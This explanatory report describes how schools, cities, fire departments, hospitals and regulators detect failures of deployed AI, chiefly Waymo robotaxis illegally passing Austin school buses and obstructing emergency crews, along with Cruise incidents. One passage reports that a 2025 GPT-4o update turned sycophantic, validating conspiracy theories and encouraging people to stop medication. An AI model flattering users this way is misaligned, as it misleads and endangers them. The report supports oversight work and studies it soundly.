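# How schools, cities, hospitals and complaint systems detect failures of deployed AI

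## Who notices when deployed AI fails, and how a report leads to a fix

Third-party detection of AI failures occurs when someone other than the company that built an AI system discovers that it is failing in ordinary use. This may be a hospital that checks an alarm's warnings against its own patient records, a fire crew that finds a driverless car blocking its way, or a driver who complains to a safety regulator. Developers test their systems before release and monitor them afterwards, but some failures appear only under conditions the tests did not include. Signs of harm are also spread among partner companies, cloud providers and the people affected, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no single actor can see all of them.

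A power cut in San Francisco shows how differently one failure can look from inside and outside a company. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut electricity to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they move. Waymo used its fleet data to report in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reported that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, which left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

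The city's emergency departments had other information. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). City dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, recorded that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters headed to two fires.

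A count of signals crossed includes none of that. But the city's information also had gaps. Its count of nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more came from Waymo's data, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). When city supervisors asked at a March 2026 hearing how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic, Waymo's representatives declined to say, according to SFCTA.

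Bystanders can't watch online AI services as they can machines on a street, and the developers of these services rely heavily on automated monitoring. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs, slower classifiers recheck flagged exchanges, and periodic reviews cover stored logs. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. That figure does not separate customers from the provider's own staff, so it is stronger evidence that automated monitoring misses incidents than that outsiders catch them.

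### Developers, deployers, users and affected institutions

The developer builds and updates an AI system, and the deployer puts it to use. A user is someone who interacts with it directly, such as a taxi passenger, a nurse reading an alarm or a person typing to a chatbot. An affected institution is a local body whose daily work the system affects, whether or not the body had any say in the matter.

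One organisation can hold more than one of these roles. Waymo is both developer and deployer. It owned all 3,067 vehicles covered by a December 2025 recall, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A hospital that buys software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is both a deployer and an affected institution. A school district whose buses share the road with robotaxis is only an affected institution, because it did not choose the cars and has no contract with the company.

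Local government may also have no legal power over the system. Texas law bars cities from regulating autonomous vehicles, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*. In California, state agencies hold most of the authority over Waymo, KQED reported.

These differences affect what an institution can do once it discovers a failure. A hospital can stop using the alarm or press the vendor to correct it, while a fire department can telephone the company responsible. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off among the bodies that might collect reports about an AI system. The company that operates the system has the most information and can change it directly, but it may define the problem narrowly or ignore the results. An outside government agency or charity has almost no information beyond the reports,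 but it can apply legal or media pressure. A hospital collecting its doctors' reports about a purchased product falls between the two. Third-party detection, meaning discovery by anyone other than the developer, includes both the hospital and the outside body.

### Eight steps from failure to remedy

A failure that an outsider sees has to pass through eight steps before anyone has reliably put it right.

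1. Notice. Someone sees that something has gone wrong. This breaks when the harm is thinly spread, or when it looks like ordinary bad luck.
2. Record. The observer keeps a note, a video or a chart entry with a time and place. This breaks when staff are busy, or when their forms have no place for the event.
3. Attribute. Someone establishes which system and which version failed, and that the system caused the event. This breaks because developers change software often and outsiders cannot see the change; the behaviour behind Waymo's recall began with a single software release.
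4. Report. The observation reaches someone who can act on it. This breaks when people cannot find the right channel, which *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, describes as a difficulty even for experienced researchers.
5. Pool. Someone puts the report together with others like it. This breaks when each recipient keeps its reports to itself.
6. Investigate. A body with access to the evidence looks for the cause. This breaks when it lacks staff, or when the developer holds the logs and will not share them.
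7. Fix. The developer or deployer changes the system or how people use it. This breaks when those who know about the problem have no hold over those who could correct it.
8. Check the fix. Someone looks for the same failure afterwards. This breaks when everyone takes the announcement of a remedy as the end of the matter.

The last step is to check whether the fix worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo's recall had stopped its cars from passing school buses with flashing lights, because most of the incidents had happened after the company said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

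Hospitals offer some of the few measurements of how many failures go unrecorded, although the figures cover all patient harm, not just harm involving AI. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), compared a sample of harm events from October 2018 with the records in hospitals' own systems. TechTarget reported that the systems had missed 49% of these events, compared with 86% in the office's 2012 work. Hospitals were no more likely to capture the more serious events than temporary harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

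Even when hospitals captured an event, they often did not investigate it. They captured 94 events, and of the 48 for which the inspector general had enough information to tell what happened next, they had investigated 17. Hospitals reported few of the captured events to federal or state authorities, according to a companion memorandum, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare). A serious AI failure may therefore not come to light by itself, even in a well-staffed institution.

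Dai and colleagues compare two American reporting systems, one that handles reports individually and one that pools them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics who analysed the complaints together found troubling trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the database. Administrators of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System watch for side effects reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, so a single report matters mainly as part of a count. During the COVID-19 vaccinations, individual doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Researchers who analysed the pooled reports later found that the added risk appeared to fall on younger men, which no doctor could have established from a few cases.

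### Four kinds of reporting channel

*Adverse event reporting* is the usual name for a system that collects accounts of harm or malfunction after a product is in use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that reporting may be mandatory or voluntary, and that some systems accept anonymous or confidential reports. For AI failures, it helps to separate mandatory reports by companies from those by institutions, and to include local records that were not created for regulators.

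Company reports tend to be prompt and detailed, because the company has the data and a deadline. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026). But the federal rule for driverless cars asks for data on collisions, with deadlines from one day to about 45 depending on severity, according to City of Austin, so it does not cover a robotaxi that blocks a fire truck without touching it. Media reports prompted NHTSA's first investigation of Waymo's conduct around school buses, according to the form that opened it, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

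Most AI products fall under no comparable duty. As of May 2026, only the European Union and California had rules requiring AI-specific incident reports, with a New York law due to take effect in 2027, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

Medical devices are the main example of institutions having a duty to report too. Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics have ten working days to report a death that they suspect a device caused, both to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and to the manufacturer. They report a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to FDA if they don't know who the manufacturer is. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but hospitals need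 not. If a device that uses AI fails to raise an alarm and the patient recovers anyway, the hospital does not have to report the failure.

Anyone can file a voluntary complaint. Patients and doctors can report a device to the FDA, and drivers can report suspected defects through NHTSA's portal. These reports can reveal problems that rule-makers did not foresee, but someone has to suspect the product, know where to report it and take the time to do so. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year from companies, hospitals and volunteers combined. It warns in *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* that a report is not in itself evidence that the device caused the event.

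Local records are made for purposes other than detecting AI failures. A dispatcher logs a call to time the response, a bus camera films drivers so that the police can fine them, and a nurse writes a chart to treat the patient. Their advantage over the other channels is that they exist even if nobody suspected the AI system. However, they seldom include the software version, and the offices that make them seldom share them.

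Some cities have begun to gather this material on purpose. Transport staff in Austin compile incidents involving autonomous vehicles from other city departments and from calls to 3-1-1, the non-emergency line. They publish the incidents on a dashboard, which they update weekly, and pass information about safety risks to the vehicles' operators. The city cautions that it has not validated the reports, and it leaves out events reported only on social media.

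### Signals, denominators and missing reports

A signal is a pattern in reports that justifies an investigation but does not prove a defect. On 8 July 2026 the head of NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. The cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. The letter from NHTSA (2026) contains no total or rate of incidents. The agency summoned the companies to meetings without these figures, but it would need both to say whose cars were worst or whether the problem was growing faster than the fleets.

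A count of failures is hard to interpret without a denominator, the number of uses or encounters in which the system could have failed. By Waymo's count, its cars had nearly 1,600 long stoppages in San Francisco and crossed 7,000 dark traffic signals. That suggests roughly one long stoppage for every four or five crossings, if the two counts cover the same hours and streets, which is not certain. A fire department knows how many times a robotaxi got in its way but usually doesn't know how many times one behaved properly nearby. A rate also leaves out consequences, since a car that stalls on an empty street counts the same as one that stalls in front of an ambulance.

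Under-reporting is the gap between the failures that happen and those that people report. Its size is usually unknown and changes over time. Press coverage of one incident may prompt people to report others they would otherwise have ignored, so reports can multiply even when the system stays the same or improves. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count of reports combines: how willing people are to report, how much the system is used, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. They also warn against treating an absence of data as an absence of harm. Public databases built from news stories overrepresent sudden, dramatic events covered in English and miss more of the slow or diffuse damage. The FDA says its medical device reports alone cannot establish how common a problem is, partly because of under-reporting and because the frequency of use is unknown.

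### What the developer already knew

When an outsider exposes a failure, the right remedy depends on whether the developer already knew about it. If the developer had missed it, the outsider's report adds new information, and the sensible response is to improve the flow of reports. If the developer knew but had not disclosed or fixed it, the report mostly adds pressure, and a stricter duty of disclosure might have achieved the same thing earlier.

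In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model behind ChatGPT, with a fault it had missed. Users complained online that the model had become sycophantic, validating conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to the volume of public complaints, and add that the fault was unusually easy to turn into a popular post.

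The school bus recall is harder to classify because Waymo could be said to have known about the problem from either of two dates. According to the chronology it filed with NHTSA, the company's own field monitoring picked up the first relevant event on 22 September 2025, and its engineers identified the underlying behaviour in October. Waymo recognised the September event as the first of its kind only in retrospect.

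The blackout falls somewhere in between. Waymo knew that its cars asked for confirmation at dark signals, and it wrote afterwards that this arrangement had worked in smaller outages. But it apparently had not foreseen the backlog that a blackout this large would cause, and the city's dispatchers were the ones who could say how that backlog affected ambulances.

Settling such cases requires knowing when the outsider first recorded the event, when it entered the developer's logs, and when the developer understood it. Outsiders can usually supply the first date. The other two tend to come from the developer's account, often written after a regulator has started asking questions.

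## School bus cameras and robotaxis in Austin

There are more dated records of Waymo's trouble with school buses than of most AI failures. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas has video of the violations it counted. Waymo had to give federal regulators its own chronology, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has published some of the letters that followed. Waymo says it found the original defect at about the time the district noticed a pattern, or slightly earlier. The district's cameras were more useful after Waymo announced a repair, because they kept recording violations.

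### A video from Atlanta

On 22 September 2025, a school bus stopped in Atlanta to let students off, with its red lights flashing. It had extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the left side, and its crossing arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children where the driver can see them. A Waymo with nobody at the wheel approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near the students getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm, according to the form NHTSA used to open its investigation.

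A phone video of the incident spread online, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The Atlanta station WXIA-TV aired a video in September, as Wessling (2025) reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign weren't visible to the car, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

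NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October. The opening form lists one incident, from the media report, and none from complaints or the company. The car hadn't hit anything, so the federal crash-reporting rule didn't apply. Investigators still thought similar earlier incidents were likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Austin ISD had better evidence of robotaxis illegally passing school buses than the regulator did, but nobody at the district had looked for it. Its buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm, and the district uses the footage to fine drivers. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that all 519 buses received the current system, from a company called BusPatrol, in 2024. The cameras automatically send suspected violations to BusPatrol,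 and district police review them before issuing a ticket, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The ticket is mailed to the vehicle's registered owner, which for a Waymo robotaxi is Waymo.

The Atlanta incident prompted the district to review its footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. The district's police said its bus drivers had not reported any violations by Waymo vehicles, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. NewsNation reported that the district had mailed more than 6,700 tickets since August, and the 19 Waymo violations known at the time would make up about one in 350 of them. A bus driver watching children cross also has little reason to remember that one of the many passing cars had no driver. The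 pattern appears only when someone sorts the violations by vehicle owner, which the district apparently had no reason to do before the Atlanta video.

### The district's count and its request

By October the district had found 12 violations. One of its lawyers wrote to Waymo on 29 October, asking for $2,100 in outstanding fines and for immediate action, NewsNation reported. Waymo replied on 5 November that it had made "certain software updates" to improve how its cars behaved around school buses.

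The district wrote again on 20 November. Its letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo's assurance. In one, a Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

Waymo told KXAN, NewsNation's affiliate in Austin, that its cars had "proceeded cautiously" when nobody was in their path. This description may be accurate even for the car that moved while the student was in the road, since the student had already crossed in front of it. Drivers have to wait for the whole stop even when their path is clear, because a child may turn back or another may follow. Children were visible in six of the videos KXAN reviewed.

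The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. This would have reduced Waymo's service by more than eight hours each school day, including both rush hours. Waymo declined. District police chief Wayne Sneed said the company did not agree with the district's risk assessment, according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Reuters asked Waymo why it had refused, but Waymo did not answer that question, according to a story kept in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures.

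The district had little power to make Waymo comply. It could easily reach the company, because its police already attended monthly meetings with Waymo and the Austin Police Department. But short of going to court, which it said it was considering, its main sanction was a $300 ticket. According to Particle's *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall*, Waymo had paid about $7,200 by mid-January 2026, the equivalent of 24 tickets.

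The letter had more effect through NHTSA. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, emailed Waymo about the district's 19 incidents (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*; Topka, 2025). She asked whether Waymo had stopped driving during the hours the district requested, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall.

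NHTSA sent Waymo a formal demand for information on 3 December. An inadequate answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December and said it would not suspend service, although the Austin authorities had asked it to, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

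### How a software release caused the violations

A recall is a legal filing, and for software it may come after the repair. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November and filed recall 25E084 on 10 December. News reports of violations "after the recall" can therefore be misleading about timing, because the repair should be judged by how the cars performed after 17 November.

Waymo's report to NHTSA describes how the fault arose. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This is sensible when a bus is trying to move. On 20 August 2025, Waymo issued a release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do, and the release was in wide use by mid-September.

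With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped or was slowing down for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The older feature had not caused this until it was combined with the new prediction method, and a test of either part alone could easily miss such an interaction.

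Waymo's fix gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over moving out of the way. The company's Field Safety Committee approved it on 30 October as a hotfix, an urgent change outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. The release also changed the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways that Waymo did not describe.

### Violations that the defect may not explain

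Waymo tied 12 citations to this defect, for events between 25 September and 14 November. Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by 14 November. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, at least seven of the district's cases had another cause, or one that Waymo had not established when it filed.

The table sets the district's count against the software on the cars. It combines the totals given by NewsNation, Austin ISD and Ekbatani.

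| Period | Violations in Austin's count | Software on the cars | Fit with the recalled defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to October | 12 | Faulty release issued 20 August, widely used from mid-September | Good for later events, poor for any in the first weeks of term |
| From then to 5 November | 2 | Faulty release | Good |
| After Waymo's letter of 5 November, to 14 November | 5 | Waymo replacing the faulty release in stages | Good for cars still waiting for the update |
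| 1 December to 12 January | 5 | Repaired release on all affected cars | Poor, unless the repair failed |

The five November violations that alarmed the district are weaker evidence against Waymo's software repair than the district suggested in its letter. All five happened before Waymo had finished installing the repair, and some or all of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. Waymo was partly responsible for the confusion, because the district had understood Waymo's letter of 5 November to mean that the updates were already in place.

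Waymo's explanation fits the early violations less well. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district's videos run from 19 August, the first day of school, to 14 November. The faulty release did not exist on 19 August and was not widely used until several weeks later, so any violations in the first weeks of term probably had another cause. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025, a spokesperson told Education Week (2026). Any that occurred before the summer holiday came months before the release, so they would also need another explanation.

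The footage also shows behaviour that the recall report does not cover. The recalled defect affects a car that stops or slows for the bus and then proceeds. KXAN saw videos in which cars did not stop, and others in which a car drove past the first stop arm and halted abruptly beside the bus. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told Ekbatani that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some didn't stop before approaching it. A car that doesn't slow down may have failed to recognise the signals, which would be a different fault from wrongly inferring that it is in the way. The "other enhancements" in the November release may have addressed faults like this, but Waymo's filing isn't detailed enough to show whether they did.

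### Whether Waymo had missed the problem

The first event that Waymo's field monitoring detected happened on the same day as the Atlanta incident. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded too early. Waymo gave no location for the event, and its description differs somewhat from NHTSA's account of the Atlanta incident, in which the car stopped before driving around the bus.

If these were the same event, Waymo's monitoring picked up an incident that a bystander also filmed, and it would be hard to know whether the monitoring or the video got the company's attention first. If they were separate, Waymo found a case that no outsider is known to have reported. Knowing which is true would not establish when Waymo understood what it had found.

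A better argument for Waymo is that it was already counting how often its cars passed school buses with stop arms extended. Its engineers found the defect in October while analyzing "increased rates" of these events, and they couldn't have noticed an increase without earlier counts. But this means there was presumably already a lower rate of illegal passing, which fits with the violations in Austin and Atlanta that the August release doesn't explain. Waymo seems to have treated some level of illegal passing as known and investigated the rise.

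District police made a different argument in The Texas Tribune (2026), that Waymo must have known about the problem because it paid each of the district's tickets on time. The October letter asking for $2,100 in outstanding fines seems to contradict this, unless those fines were not yet due. Paying a ticket shows that the company received notice of the violation, but not that anyone told the engineers. Whether the engineers knew may not matter much for responsibility, since the company is accountable for what its departments know, but it matters for detection, because a ticket that stops at the accounts office doesn't help anyone find a software fault.

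The district's first letter probably did not start the repair. Waymo approved the hotfix one day after the letter's date, and its engineers must have traced the cause and written new software before then. Federal pressure is harder to rule out, because NHTSA opened its evaluation 13 days before the approval and had already been in contact with Waymo about the Atlanta incident. The evidence suggests that Waymo found the defect through its own analysis, though a bystander's video and the regulator's questions may have sped up the work. The district's clearest contribution in 2025 was to the recall, because its November letter led NHTSA to ask about one.

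On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo to state how it first learned of each incident, through which internal process or outside report, and which software version the car was running. The agency also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo had until 20 January to answer.

### What the cameras recorded after the repair

On 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished the update, a Waymo passed an Austin school bus while students were boarding. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, Sneed said in a statement quoted by Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. He concluded that the new programming had not resolved the issue. This was the first violation in the district's count that could not be explained by a car not yet having the update.

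In early December the district lent Waymo buses and a parking lot to help it test the software. Ekbatani reported that the four-hour session used two Waymo cars and seven buses from different manufacturers. A session like this can show whether the cars recognise different models of bus, lights and stop arms. But it is unlikely to reproduce a fault that had appeared about 1.5 times a week across all of Waymo's driving in the city and may have depended on traffic, road layout or the movement of other vehicles. Hafezizadeh said the company had "another two or three violations" afterwards.

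Particle dated three more videos to 11, 12 and 19 December. In one, a car slowed but did not fully stop while an adult and a child were crossing. These three incidents and those of 1 December and 12 January raised the district's total from 19 to 24.

An independent body has published a detailed account of only one violation, the one on 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, flashing its red lights and extending two stop arms. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the adjacent lane.

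The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, who can advise the car. Another passenger vehicle passed the bus before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash, and the Waymo was the only one the NTSB identified as driving itself.

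This failure differed from the recalled defect. The car had stopped, and nothing in the NTSB's account indicates that its software had classified it as blocking the bus. The car sent the assistant the right question, but the assistant answered incorrectly. The NTSB has not yet explained why, or what the assistant could see. A repair to the driving software would have prevented the error only if it had raised the software's confidence enough to make the question unnecessary, or had stopped the car from acting on the assistant's reply.

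On the bus's video, however, a car that misjudges the traffic looks much the same as one that follows bad advice from remote assistance. The district could establish that the violations had continued, which was what it most needed to know. It could not tell whether Waymo's repair had failed or some other part of the system was at fault, because only the company had the record of the car's question to remote assistance and the answer. NHTSA had asked about the role of remote assistance in its December request, more than a month before this incident.

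The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January and made the school district a party to it, alongside Waymo. It also identified a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route. The Texas Tribune reported 25 tickets by early March. On 25 March, another Waymo passed a bus that was loading children, and the NTSB added that case to its inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

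### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's main defence is that the updates made its cars better than human drivers at dealing with school buses. FOX 7 Austin quoted this claim from the company's recall announcement. Waymo's Safety Board had considered rates of illegal passing by human drivers, among other information. The company also reported no collisions connected with the defect and no injuries.

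Human drivers often pass stopped school buses, as the scene on East Oltorf Street and the district's 6,700 tickets show. But the number of tickets can't be used to judge whether Waymo's cars are better or worse, because human drivers vastly outnumber them. The comparison needs the number of times each group met a stopped bus. Waymo's safety chief told Education Week that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. A comparison in Austin would need that figure for the city alone and a matching one for human drivers.

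Even if Waymo is right, the comparison doesn't fully address the district's complaint. Hafezizadeh attributed a fall in violations since the BusPatrol cameras arrived to fewer repeat offenders. Fines can teach individual drivers to stop for buses, but they don't change software, and a fault in a shared release can affect every car that runs it. The district was also concerned with something narrower than whether robotaxis are worse than people. It wanted one company, which controlled all of its cars centrally, to keep them away from children until it had corrected a known fault. Waymo could have done that by giving up some rides, while no one can ask the same of thousands of separate drivers.

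### The federal query into the repair

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its original evaluation with a recall query, RQ26006, which will also look for the cause of the later incidents. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those that Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Austin's published figures don't match NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the repair. The district counted 19 violations before 17 November 2025, and the reports described above identify only seven after it. Either NHTSA knows of many later incidents that are not in the district's count, or it left out many of the earlier ones. The agency's filing lists eight citations from the Austin district but marks as confidential both the number of incidents from the manufacturer and the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA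 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If the missing incidents come from Waymo's own records, the company knew of many more violations than the cameras had caught, and the district's evidence covered only a small part of the problem. The confidential figures could prove this inference wrong.

Waymo responded to the query by saying that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is compatible with NHTSA's statement, since most of the later incidents could have happened between November 2025 and March 2026. The lack of citations is also some evidence of improvement in Austin, if the district's cameras have kept running as before. A fault as frequent as the one in autumn 2025 should have produced more tickets by November 2026, even allowing for the summer holiday. The evidence is much weaker in places where buses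 have no cameras or the police don't issue tickets from the footage, because a car there can pass a school bus without being cited.

A recall query is not a finding that the repair failed. If NHTSA concludes that the repair was inadequate, it can press Waymo for a new or wider recall. The NTSB's investigation was also still open in November 2026, and neither agency had published a cause for the violations that followed the update, except for the NTSB's preliminary account of the remote assistant's mistake.

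## Records kept by fire departments, police and city governments

Austin's school district could count illegal passes because its buses already carried cameras, but fire crews had nothing comparable. When driverless cars began obstructing San Francisco's fire engines in 2022, firefighters recorded the incidents on an internal form for unusual events. Transport officials in San Francisco and Austin also compiled larger logs from complaints by residents and city workers. No regulator was collecting reports of such incidents unless they ended in a collision.

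### San Francisco's "Unusual Occurrence" forms

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 5 April 2022, the San Francisco Fire Department's Engine 12 was driving to a fire with its lights and sirens on when a garbage truck blocked its lane. The engine would normally have driven around the truck, but a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, came the other way and stopped beside the truck. The engine's officer wrote on an *Unusual Occurrence* form that the engine could not get through until the garbage collector ran back and moved the truck.

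On 12 June 2022, a driverless car approached hoses full of pressurized water that lay across a street at another fire. It stopped completely, then drove over them at 10 to 15 mph. The crew reported no damage or injuries. But Tumlin, Chang and Hillis (2023) explained on the city's behalf, in *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145*, that a car can burst a full hose and cut off the water, and that an empty hose can catch in the wheels and sweep firefighters off their feet.

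On 21 March 2023, a windstorm brought down overhead trolley wires on Clay Street, and the crew of Engine 41 closed a block with caution tape and signs. Two Cruise cars drove through the tape, caught a wire on their roof equipment and dragged it uphill through a second line of tape until the tension stopped them. The transit agency had already cut the power. Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, found four reports from that day, more than from any other, and noted that a record number of trees had fallen. As in the blackout of December 2025, the cars caused the most trouble when city crews were busiest.

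These forms are better evidence than most complaints from the public because they usually give a time, a place and a dispatch number, which a company could match to its own logs. At a hearing in August 2023, city officials said that Cruise and Waymo had reviewed a sample of incidents and both cited errors by remote advisers, whereas a firefighter beside the car could see only that it wouldn't move. Some forms lack basic details. On 18 April 2023, for example, a Cruise car sat in a fire scene for about ten minutes and drove off before the crew could photograph it or note its number plate.

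The forms almost certainly undercount the problem. Senior officers add comments as each form goes up the chain of command, and in April 2023 several of them called the cars a daily problem. One suggested a formal letter asking the state to end the programme. Yet the city could cite only 18 written reports when it responded to a draft decision that the state published on 11 May. There is also some double counting, as two forms dated 14 April 2023 appear to describe the same car driving through the same hose drill.

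By 7 August the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, could cite 55 reports. Mission Local attributed the increase to the companies' growing activity. But Mission Local had published more than a dozen of the reports on 1 May, and the department renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" in June. Both could have made crews more willing to report incidents, so the number of incidents may not have tripled in three months.

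### Why the city could not give a rate

For the year to June 2023, the city's wider log contained almost 600 incidents reported by residents and city workers, including unexpected stops, erratic driving and traffic violations. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023) called this total "likely a fraction of actual incidents".

The California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether robotaxi companies may carry paying passengers, asked San Francisco how many times a driverless car had stopped unexpectedly in the city. The city answered that it didn't know, because Cruise and Waymo did not disclose their counts. The figures were also missing from the public copy of a Cruise filing to federal regulators. California's regulators collected no data on how often such incidents happened or what effects they had.

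The fire department could have calculated on its own what share of its calls a robotaxi disrupted. That share would have been tiny, since the department had 55 reports for the whole city and a single engine company, Engine 3, answered about 9,100 calls a year. But there were only a few hundred robotaxis, and Cruise's chief executive was talking about several thousand. To predict what a fleet that size would do, the city needed to divide the reports by the number of times the existing cars met an emergency vehicle or a fire scene, and only the companies could supply that number.

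At the hearing, the companies disclosed some figures for the first time, including the number of cars they had on the road. Cruise counted 177 "vehicle retrieval events" and took an average of 14 minutes to resolve them. The companies had defined this category themselves, and it left out cases where Cruise got a car moving again without sending anyone. Tumlin and colleagues could not tell whether the 14 minutes began when the car stopped or when Cruise decided that it needed retrieving.

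### The state approves expansion

On 10 August 2023, three days after the hearing, the commission approved the companies' expansion. Cruise could charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, with no limit on fleet size. It did not have to report the kinds of incidents the city had logged. The city had asked for gradual expansion that depended on measured performance.

Tumlin and colleagues, who were asking the commission to reconsider, wrote that it had acknowledged being "concerned about potential risks, known and unknown" but applied only the minimum requirements from an earlier decision. The objectors had many incident reports but no incident rate, largely because the commission had never made the companies provide the data. The lack of a rate strengthened the case for judging applicants by requirements published in advance. But the commission had begun work on new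 reporting rules in May, and it could have made better reporting a condition of expansion.

A week after the vote, a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire truck responding to an emergency, and the two collided. The crash sent a passenger to hospital, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Firefighters had already described similar incidents. In March, a battalion chief had reported that a Waymo moved aside for his siren, then turned back towards his vehicle as he passed.

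A crash on 2 October 2023 ended Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco. A human driver hit a woman and fled, and she landed in the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits later that month. General Motors announced in December 2024 that it was closing the robotaxi project.

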